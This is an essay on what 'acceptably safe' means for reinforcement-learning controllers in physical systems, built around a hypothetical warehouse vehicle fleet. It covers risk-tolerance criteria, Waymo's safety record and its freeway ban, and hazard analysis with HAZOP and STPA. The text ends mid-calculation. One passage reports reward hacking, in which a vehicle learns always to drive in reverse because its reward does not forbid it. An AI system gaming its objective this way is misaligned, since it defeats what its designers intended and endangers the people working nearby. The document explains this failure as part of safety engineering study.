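# What Counts as Acceptably Safe Reinforcement Learning: Specifying Safety Requirements for Learning Agents in Physical Systems

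## What a learned controller is and why "acceptably safe" needs defining

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller by trial and error. Engineers let a program act, score the results, and adjust the program to score higher. The method became famous through computer games, and engineers now also use it for machines that move among people, such as robots and vehicles. Nobody writes down in advance what the finished controller will do in a given situation. That makes RL attractive where the right behaviour is hard to spell out, but it also makes it hard to say whether the controller is what safety engineers call "acceptably safe".

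In a hypothetical warehouse, 50 driverless vehicles carry goods while people work on the same floor. Each vehicle runs for 4,000 hours a year. A mission, meaning one trip from pick-up to drop-off, lasts 6 minutes, and the navigation controller, trained with RL, makes 10 decisions a second. The company will accept at most one harmful contact with a person per million vehicle-hours. Safety engineers call such a figure a tolerable rate, and this example takes it as given for now.

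### How the vehicle learns

The usual vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on RL, whose chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the basic model. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and selects an action. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Control engineers use older terms, calling the agent the controller, the environment the plant and the action the control signal.

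For the warehouse vehicle, the state might consist of the distances that a laser scanner measures, the vehicle's own speed, and the direction of the drop-off point. The action is a speed command for each wheel. The policy is the rule that turns the one into the other. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, after which everything resets; here it is one mission. Training searches for the policy π that makes the total reward over an episode as large as possible on average:

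maximise over π: E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

T is the last step of the episode, and E is the average over all the ways an episode can turn out. The average matters for safety because an event that happens in very few missions hardly changes it.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. A worn brake pad or a dusty scanner lens is therefore a change in the policy's environment, though the warehouse manager would call it a fault in the vehicle.

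They also insist that the reward should express what the designer wants and not how to get it. If a chess program earns reward for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, work through a case close to the warehouse: a wheeled vehicle that delivers goods in a simulated space containing an obstacle and several zones that could damage the load. Its reward grows as it gets nearer to the goal. Each step in an unsafe zone costs 0.1 and hitting the obstacle costs 10, so one collision weighs as much as a hundred steps in a zone. That ratio is a safety judgement, even though it looks like a tuning parameter. (The formula as printed subtracts a cost that is already negative, which taken literally would pay the vehicle for collisions. The text makes clear that the team meant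 a penalty. A slip like that in real training code need not cause any error message; training could run normally and produce a vehicle that drives into things.)

Even when the reward's signs are right, a policy can score well in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has learned always to drive in reverse. Nothing in the reward rules this out, but driving in reverse could be dangerous, depending on how the vehicle carries its load.

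Training takes an enormous number of attempts, many of which end badly, so engineers normally run it in a simulator. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports a four-legged robot whose control policies were trained quickly in simulation and then used on the real machine with no further training. Other teams let the policy keep learning after the transfer. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) studies this method and mentions an earlier finding that policies trained with soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, got worse when they moved to real hardware. The warehouse company takes a more conservative approach. Its engineers train the policy in a simulator, stop the learning, and install the result on all 50 vehicles. This is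 a frozen policy, meaning that nothing that happens on the warehouse floor changes it.

### The words of safety engineering

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the basic terms in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, such as a crushed foot, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Leveson's *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. The narrower definition suits a controller better, because a controller can affect the state of its vehicle but cannot control where people walk. A vehicle going too fast to stop within the distance it can see to be clear is in a hazardous state, whether or not anyone is standing there.

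Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A bruised shin once a month and a broken leg once in ten years are different risks, even though both may come from the same hazard.

A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "The vehicle shall always be able to stop within the distance its scanner shows to be clear." "The vehicle shall drive carefully" is not a safety requirement, because no test could determine whether the vehicle meets it.

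Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the warehouse, the safety case would claim that these 50 vehicles are acceptably safe in this building and support that claim with brake tests, records of simulated missions and the layout of the walkways. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define the term in almost the same way. Both definitions contain the words "acceptably safe", so anyone writing a safety case needs to know what those words mean.

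### What changes when nobody writes the rules

If a programmer had written the vehicle's controller by hand, it would contain an instruction to brake when the clear distance falls below the stopping distance. An assessor could find that line, compare it with the requirement, and test the behaviour on either side of the threshold. In modern RL the policy is usually a neural network, a large collection of numbers that training has adjusted until the reward was high, and no line in it corresponds to the requirement. Any braking is a by-product of the reward and the situations that came up in training.

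Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, identifies under-specificity and opacity as two sources of trouble here. Under-specificity is the gap between what people intend and the concrete specification developers work from. Opacity means that people cannot readily explain how the network arrives at its output. Imrie and colleagues add that an assessor learns little from checking single decisions, because whether an action was safe often depends on the sequence around it. For example, a moderate speed that is fine in an empty aisle may be a mistake two seconds before a blind corner. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call safety cases for RL components challenging to construct.

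According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), safety requirements are often straightforward to state, and the hard part is proving that a controller meets them. An analyst has to follow the controller and its surroundings together over time and show that they can't reach an unsafe state. This seems right for requirements of the form "never enter these states". The warehouse company needs a different kind of requirement, because people step out from behind shelves and a vehicle that could never touch anyone would probably have to stand still. The company has to specify how often contact may happen, how severe it may be, and under what conditions, and none of these is straightforward to state.

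### Bragg and Habli's question

The question has been in print since at least 2018, when Bragg and Habli's *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* proposed an outline safety case for RL systems. Bragg worked at the missile manufacturer MBDA and Habli at the University of York. The paper, which they presented at a workshop on AI safety engineering, discusses how to argue that an RL system is safe and reports no experiment.

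The outline uses Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language in which boxes hold claims and links show which claims support which. The top claim is that the RL system is "acceptably safe", and four sub-claims support it. The first is that the system is in a safe configuration, which for the warehouse means that the vehicles' current policy behaves acceptably. The second is that it can reconfigure safely, meaning that changes from learning introduce no new hazardous behaviour. The third is that if it cannot reconfigure safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state. The fourth concerns the fail-safe state itself. For a vehicle, that state is presumably standing still with the brakes on, but this still needs a safety argument because a stopped vehicle could block a fire exit.

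The outline is an argument by cases. At any moment the system is in one of these four conditions, and each guarantees at least a minimum of safety, so the system is acceptably safe. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for each case to others. They also have in mind a system that keeps learning in service, so it may later decide differently in the same situation. A frozen policy does not change in this way. For the warehouse vehicles, safe reconfiguration therefore becomes a question about releasing a new version of the policy, and the argument depends mostly on the first sub-claim, that the policy is safe as it stands.

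Around this outline they list seven areas in which they see unsolved problems. The right-hand column below applies each to the warehouse.

| Challenge area | Question | On the warehouse floor |
|---|---|---|
| Societal acceptance | Whose values should the system embody? | Floor staff bear the risk; the owner gets the faster deliveries |
| Risk versus benefits | Do the benefits outweigh the safety risks, and is that a high enough bar? | Fewer forklift trips might prevent more injuries than the vehicles cause |
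| Cost versus reward | How can a system learn from bad outcomes that still have to be safe? | Too heavy a penalty for nearness yields a vehicle that barely moves |
| Monitoring and feedback | What should trigger a reconfiguration? | Hard braking near people gives a warning before the first injury does |
| Learning constraints | Does safety require limits on how the system learns? | A vehicle that never trains near people gets no practice at passing them |
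| Fail safe | When and how should the system fall back? | An abrupt stop is a poor choice in front of a forklift |
| Intelligent safety | Can the system update its own safety case and explain its choices? | Every new policy version makes part of the old argument stale |

### Preventing failures or adapting to surprises

Bragg and Habli explain much of the difficulty using a contrast from *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Safety-I aims to make as few things as possible go wrong. Engineers predict how components can fail, impose constraints to prevent those failures, and write a safety case that is valid as long as the predictions are correct. Safety-II aims to make as many things as possible go right, which depends on adjusting to conditions that nobody foresaw. If one operation in 10,000 fails, engineers using Safety-I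 study that failure, while those using Safety-II also study how the other 9,999 succeeded. Bragg and Habli argue that Safety-I has limited use for a learning system, because designers cannot list its failure modes in advance, and that RL resembles the way people cope with changing circumstances.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because the EUROCONTROL paper is about people, mainly controllers and pilots who adjust their work to the traffic. It accepts that the "either it works or it has failed" view is valid for technological systems and their components, and it recommends combining the two approaches. An air traffic controller who improvises knows the purpose of the job, whereas an RL agent adjusts toward its reward, which may not capture that purpose. The history behind the contrast is also disputed. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that "Safety-I" bears little or no resemblance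 to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years, and Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, contrasts Safety-II with a holistic approach based on systems theory. For the warehouse, the contrast is still useful for asking which failures the company can foresee and prevent, and what the vehicle will do in a situation nobody anticipated.

Bragg and Habli suggest that if engineers constrain what an agent may learn, they may stop it from finding the safest course of action and limit it to a human idea of "safe" that is too pessimistic. They compare the agent to a child who learns about hot surfaces by touching one. They tentatively suggest training the agent in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, but warn that simulation differs from reality.

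The worry seems to cover two situations that call for different answers. During training in a simulator, a collision uses up only computing time, and there is a good case for allowing some. In service, a frozen policy no longer learns, so a constraint cannot impair its learning, but it can still block a good action. For example, a rule that every vehicle must stop when a person comes near would also stop a vehicle that was moving out of that person's way. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Bragg and Habli offer an analogy but no measurements.

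### The term that stayed open

Bragg and Habli note, as context for the top claim, that "acceptably safe" needs a definition, but they don't supply one. Their closing list of further work covers constraining learning, safety monitoring that evolves with the system, and systems that update their own safety case, but it doesn't include defining the term.

Standards alone do not settle what counts as acceptably safe. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, and explains tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. This definition rules out the popular reading of "safe" as free of all risk, but it sets no numerical limit. The RL literature is even less settled. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe RL" in it: consistent performance, keeping within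 constraints, having the right objective, and allowing a human to intervene. A constraint at least includes a limit, but someone must choose its value on grounds outside the mathematics. Koopman adds that the car industry's criterion, absence of unreasonable risk, sets too low a bar.

Habli returned to the matter in 2025 and defined AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Anyone who uses the word "acceptable" then has to answer two questions: acceptable to whom, and given what else? Habli regards these as social questions that the people affected should help decide.

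The warehouse company first has to set its tolerable rate and defend it to the people on the warehouse floor. It then derives requirements on the policy from the hazards and chooses a mathematical form for them, often a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping an expected cost under a limit. It also needs rules for the learning phase and for later changes to the policy. It may add a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. Finally, it tests whether the vehicles meet the requirements and tries to convince a certifier that they do.

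## Setting the level of acceptable risk

The warehouse company's 50 vehicles together run 200,000 hours a year. At its tolerable rate of one harmful contact per million vehicle-hours, the company is accepting

200,000 hours × (1 contact / 1,000,000 hours) = 0.2 contacts a year,

or one every five years on average. If contacts happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 18%. Someone who works there for ten years should expect about two.

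The rate is an example, and no standard or regulator prescribes it. A real company would have to justify its figure, and the several established ways of doing so can lead to different conclusions about whether the same vehicles are acceptably safe.

### Rates graded by severity

Civil aviation sets fixed limits on failure rates, with stricter limits for worse harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how a manufacturer of large aircraft can apply them. The manufacturer lists the failure conditions, meaning the states that one or more failures could put the aircraft in. It judges how severe the effects of each condition would be and shows that the condition is rare enough for that severity.

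| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

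The one-in-a-billion figure has a rough origin. In the 1960s the British regulators who worked on Concorde put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that hazards in the aircraft's systems accounted for a tenth of these. Checking every hazard against a combined total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 system-related ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

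10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore applies to each failure condition separately. By this reckoning, an aircraft with 100 such conditions could have a catastrophic system failure once every ten million flight hours. The FAA has kept these values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, but it does not treat them as accident-rate goals. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

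The FAA intends these numbers for hazards it calls "statistically controllable", which makes them hard to apply to a learned controller. Engineers can estimate how quickly a pump will wear out by measuring other pumps. But a policy that misjudges forklifts with shiny loads may make the same mistake whenever such a load appears, so the accident rate depends on the warehouse's traffic as much as on the policy. The FAA accepts disciplined development methods for design errors in complex systems, which can't be tested exhaustively, and expects more rigor where a malfunction would do more harm. It also considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to flight crews' errors. The same difficulty may apply to a controller that steers among people, since its task is more like a pilot's than a pump's.

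One precedent in the circular may suit learned controllers better. Aircraft evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for showing compliance with a rate, so for some evacuation equipment it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Similarly, the warehouse company could put barriers at its blind corners without first calculating how often the policy would make mistakes there.

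Grading by severity is worth borrowing in any case. The company's rate covers every harmful contact, so a bruised shin and a death count the same. At one per million hours it falls between the aviation limits for "major" and "hazardous" effects, which makes it fairly strict for bruises and lax for deaths. (The comparison is loose, because the aviation limits apply to single failure conditions and the company's rate to all contacts together.)

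### As low as reasonably practicable

British workplace law requires the people responsible for a risk to do what they reasonably can to reduce it. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wants risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's guide for its staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, traces the test to the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and must reduce it unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

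ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject any measure that costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, the employer may have to pay for a measure even when its cost exceeds its benefit, and the larger the risk, the greater that excess can be. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would obviously be proportionate.

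HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets two limits, and the rule applies between them. Above the upper limit, HSE regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional cases. This limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million per year for either group, HSE regards the risk as "broadly acceptable" and would not usually ask for further measures to reduce it. Between the limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that it is ALARP.

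Comparing the warehouse with these limits takes two more assumptions, because HSE's figures are deaths per person per year and the company's are contacts per vehicle-hour. Suppose that 100 people share the floor and that one harmful contact in 100 is fatal. Then the average risk per person is

0.2 contacts a year × 1/100 fatal ÷ 100 people = 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

or 1 in 50,000. That is a fiftieth of the upper limit for workers and twenty times the broadly acceptable level. The company is in the middle region, so it can't stop at its chosen rate. If a lower speed limit near the packing stations would halve the contacts and cost a few seconds per mission, it has to adopt the lower limit. The average also conceals differences between people. A packer who stands beside a blind corner all day may run ten times the risk of a colleague at the far end of the building.

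Staying under the upper limit is weak evidence that a system is acceptably safe. HSE says the limits "rarely bite" because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. HSE also describes the limits as guidelines to be read with common sense, but industry widely uses them as targets. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise this practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

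The main weakness of ALARP for learned controllers is its reliance on precedent. HSE inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, which may not exist for a new technology. HSE then expects the employer to follow whatever good practice does apply, look for further measures, and weigh each from first principles. This could become demanding for an RL policy, because another round of simulator training may cost little beyond computing time and engineers' wages. A company would struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate if the training reliably reduced contacts. However, HSE does not require employers to match the best risk control anyone has achieved, and it states explicitly that someone can still be injured when a risk is ALARP.

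### The old system and the background death rate

Railway engineers often judge a new system by the one it replaces. The French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), or GAMAB, requires a new transport system to be no riskier overall than a comparable existing one. The numerical limit comes from the existing system's record. If the warehouse's forklifts used to hit someone twice a year, a new system with 0.2 contacts a year would pass easily.

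GAMAB is simple to explain and hard to argue with when the old record is good. But a poor record gives a lenient limit, and many companies don't know their record because staff report broken legs but not near misses. GAMAB also compares only overall risk, so it allows a change that puts some people in more danger if the total falls. Suppose the forklifts mostly injured their own drivers, in tip-overs, and the new vehicles mostly injure people on foot. Total injuries could fall while the risk to packers doubles.

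Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, takes its yardstick from population statistics. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it alongside GAMAB and ALARP. The method starts with the age group that has the lowest death rate, children of roughly 5 to 15 in developed countries, for whom it assumes about 2 deaths per 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not add noticeably to that rate. The usual reading allows it 5%, on the reasoning that a person is exposed to many technical systems at once:

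2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

This limit of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times stricter than HSE's upper limit for workers. On the assumptions above, the warehouse's risk of 1 in 50,000 is twice what MEM allows, though well within the British limit. MEM protects each individual regardless of how bad the old system was. But the 5% share is a convention, and the baseline is dated because death rates among children have fallen in many rich countries.

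### Comparison with a human driver

When a machine takes over a task from people, the obvious benchmark is how well people do it. Two versions of this benchmark are in use for road vehicles. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving proposed that authorities should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks", which engineers now usually call a positive risk balance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and overall road safety should improve.

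The choice of human driver for comparison greatly affects how strict the requirement is. Average crash figures include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a vehicle can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The British standard of a careful and competent driver rules out such a vehicle, but nobody keeps separate crash statistics for these drivers, and the Act sets no crash rate. Positive risk balance is easier to measure and less demanding. In aviation, the European regulator EASA uses a similar idea, which it calls net safety benefit.

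For the warehouse, the nearest equivalent to a careful and competent driver is a trained forklift operator who keeps to the site's speed limits. The company may have a few years of records on such operators, but they probably contain too few injuries to estimate a usable injury rate.

### From "safer than people" to "acceptable"

The popular argument runs from a human comparison straight to a verdict: these vehicles have fewer accidents than people, therefore they are acceptably safe. Written out, it needs five premises:

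1. On comparable trips, the automated vehicles are involved in less harm than human drivers.
2. They will go on being safer, in the places they drive next and with the software they run next.
3. The harms in the statistics are the ones that matter.
4. A lower total is enough, whoever suffers what remains.
5. The amount of harm that human drivers cause is itself acceptable.

The robotaxi company Waymo provides the best test of the argument, because it has the longest published record of any driverless service. Its driving system combines maps, several kinds of sensor and many software components, some of them trained on recorded human driving. Because the system is not simply an RL policy, its record is only indirect evidence about RL.

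The evidence for the claim of less harm is strong. Waymo's city-by-city figures total about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. An 82% reduction of 841 crashes implies roughly 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance and 185 for Waymo, regardless of fault. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo gives a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Three is a small number to base a percentage on, but even if Waymo was lucky and the long-run figure is nearer nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

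Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, so the work of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, is especially valuable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, which counts against the suspicion that cautious robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit from behind more often.

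It is less certain that the advantage will continue. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) breaks the IIHS result down by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. A company's average could therefore worsen as it expands into harder cities, even if its cars stay the same. The advantage may also vary by type of road. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human benchmarks for surface streets, and that comparison is poor evidence about freeways.

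### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stressed that the construction site incident involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

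Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second freeway halt of the year. To regain permission, the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions.

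The ban is consistent with the crash statistics. A car that drives through a closed work zone and hits nobody adds miles to the injury crash rate but no crashes. It has still been in a hazardous state in Leveson's sense, since workers could have been standing in its path. The DMV judged the behaviour rather than the injuries it caused, and it had evidence that the problem was persistent, because the incursions continued after corrective actions and restrictions. The premise that injury statistics capture everything that matters therefore fails here, and a company that relied on them alone would have had no reason to stop.

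A serious argument against the freeway ban is that it puts some passengers into human-driven cars, so it may cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than people on freeways too. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, makes a related complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. We can't tell from benchmarks for surface streets how Waymo's cars compare with people on freeways. Given that uncertainty and the unrepaired fault, the DMV's decision seems reasonable. Requiring proof on construction zones is also narrower than requiring the cars to be flawless.

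Adkins's complaint also applies to the last premise. If society quietly accepts the human driving record, that is a reason to allow safer vehicles on the road, but a poor reason to make that record the permanent limit. Society tolerates human driving largely because it has had no alternative. Once a company can reach a tenth of the human injury rate at modest cost, stopping at half would fail the ALARP test. Beating the average driver therefore seems a good minimum for allowing vehicles into service, but they must also meet other criteria before their risk can be called acceptable.

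### What a learned policy adds

All 50 warehouse vehicles run the same policy, so they share its mistakes. Fifty forklift drivers have different habits, and one driver being tired does not make the others tired. The three cars in the Route 101 closure illustrate the difference, which an average rate does not show. The fleet might have an isolated contact every five years. Or it might have none for decades, until the company installs a version that fails to recognise people in a new style of reflective jacket, and ten people are hurt before anyone withdraws it. If that happens once in 50 years, the average is 0.2 contacts a year in both cases.

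Most people would find harm worse when it is clustered in one event than when it is spread out, and regulators treat clustered harm separately. HSE proposes that an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year, whatever the risk to each individual. In aviation, the FAA expects a manufacturer that multiplies small probabilities to check that the failures are independent, including by looking for shared errors in specification and design. A fleet of 50 vehicles that all run the same policy would fail this check if anyone counted them as independent safeguards.

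Software updates create a different problem. Waymo's 271 million miles cover several years and many software versions, so the average describes a series of systems, some of which are no longer in use. Suppose the warehouse company releases a new policy every quarter, and each version runs for 50,000 fleet hours. At the tolerable rate, the company should expect 0.05 contacts in that time. A version ten times worse than allowed would produce 0.5 on average, and would have about a 61% chance of finishing its quarter without a contact. The accident record is therefore nearly useless for catching a bad release. For any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. That seems a sensible minimum for a new policy too, although it is harder to say what has changed in a neural network.

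Some people bear the risk and get little in return. Waymo passengers choose to take it, unlike road workers inside a closure or packers whose employer buys driverless vehicles. HSE accounts for this by setting limits ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers. It also warns that a low average risk can fall unfairly on vulnerable groups. Bragg and Habli want the definition of "acceptably safe" to reflect a fair distribution of risks, costs and benefits among everyone the system affects.

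The premise that a lower total is enough is therefore the hardest of the five to defend by measurement, because crash counts cannot show that the risk is distributed fairly. The people exposed to it must have a say. The British approach to tolerable risk began with this idea. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield concluded in his report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and he asked HSE to publish guidelines so that the public could form an opinion. A warehouse company can do the same on a small scale by showing its staff the figure of one contact every five years, telling them what injuries it expects, and letting them object before the vehicles arrive.

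After such a discussion, the company would probably no longer rely on a single number. It could keep one harmful contact per million vehicle-hours as the overall ceiling for vehicles in service, and decide separately how much harm to accept during training. It could also set a much lower rate for serious injuries and a limit on the risk to the most exposed person on the floor. It could apply all these limits afresh to every new version of the policy. And it could list behaviours, such as entering a closed aisle, that would require taking the whole fleet out of service even when nobody is hurt.

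## Turning hazards into requirements on the agent

A limit of one harmful contact per million vehicle-hours applies to outcomes and doesn't specify how the policy should approach a blind corner. To derive the required behaviour from the limit, the company describes the conditions its vehicles will work in and searches them for hazards. It then decides which part of the system must deal with each hazard and writes down what that part must do in a form someone can check.

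### The conditions of use

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for. The warehouse company can start from ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard for automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots and similar machines. The standard classifies the spaces where these trucks operate by who may enter. No one may enter a confined zone, only authorized people may enter a restricted zone, and a public zone is open to people with no training or awareness. The standard does not cover trucks meant for public zones, or the extra hazards of freezers and other severe conditions.

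The company's ODD might be a restricted zone with trained staff and forklifts, level dry concrete, normal indoor temperatures and a top speed of 2 m/s. Every later requirement depends on these conditions. If the roof leaks onto the concrete, the stopping distances and anything the company derived from them are wrong.

### Searching for hazards

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of the standard methods of searching for hazards, in the 1970s. A team of experts divides the system into parts and lists the quantities that matter in each, such as pressure or flow. The team then combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to suggest ways the system could depart from its design. For the vehicle's speed command, "more" suggests entering an aisle too fast, "less" suggests creeping across a forklift route, and "reverse"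 suggests backing toward someone the scanner can't see. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the study depends on which quantities the team picks, and that adapting the guide words to a new field takes expertise.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapt the guide words for machine learning and apply them to the whole machine, the development process and the inside of the neural network. For instance, "less", which a chemical engineer might use for too little water, means too little data in the development process. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. "No action" after a lost camera signal can send the vehicle off course, and labelling mistakes in the training data can make it recognise objects poorly. The published example covers only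 the camera system, not the vehicle's RL motion planner.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, which makes it a natural fit for a learned controller. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, begins with the losses that the people involved want to prevent. For the warehouse these could be injury to a person (L1) and damage to goods (L2). The analysts then list the hazards that lead to them:

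- H1: The vehicle is moving too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead. [L1, L2]
- H2: The vehicle is standing in an escape route. [L1]
- H3: The vehicle's load is close to tipping. [L1, L2]

The handbook advises keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" does not belong on the list because it is one possible cause of H1. The word "unsafe" doesn't belong there either, since the list is supposed to define it. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H1 becomes "The vehicle must always be able to stop within the clear distance ahead."

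Next the analysts draw the control structure, which shows which parts of the system send commands to which, and what information comes back. In the warehouse, fleet software sends missions to the policy, the policy sends speed commands to the wheels, and the scanner and wheel sensors send back data. For each command, the analysts then consider four ways it could lead to a hazard.

| How the command leads to a hazard | Warehouse example | Requirement on the policy |
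|---|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not brake when a pallet stands in its path [H1] | Brake whenever the clear distance falls below the stopping distance |
| Given | The policy brakes hard while turning with a tall load [H3] | Keep speed in turns low enough that hard braking cannot tip the load |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy slows down only after it has entered a blind corner [H1] | Reach corner speed before the corner |
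| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy keeps the vehicle halted in front of a fire exit [H2] | Do not choose a waiting place in an escape route |

Each entry in the middle column names the controller, the command, the way it goes wrong, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The handbook also tells analysts to keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail in the worst case. The first row therefore stays even if the vehicle has a bumper that stops it on contact.

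This step is harder with a neural network because it outputs only wheel speeds, with no separate "brake" command to analyse. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore look for unsafe actions by experiment. They split a mission into phases, test the trained policy on each phase under disturbances, and trace the failures to the four types.

Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to fly around trees. It succeeded in every test flight in still air and in a light breeze of 2.25 m/s. The success rate was 95% in wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three lowered the success rate to 90% even without wind. The team concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles that don't vary in size.

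Deriving a limit on the ODD from the policy's measured behaviour is useful, and the figure would have been hard to get from analysis on paper. But the limit looks generous. If the team flew 20 times at each wind speed, as it did in its baseline test, a 95% success rate means one flight in 20 failed. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m on flights counted as successes, so the success rate did not measure compliance with the safety requirement.

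### Why half a metre is not enough

The warehouse company might first try the requirement "The vehicle shall stay at least 0.5 m away from people." Anyone with a recording could check it. But suppose that the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

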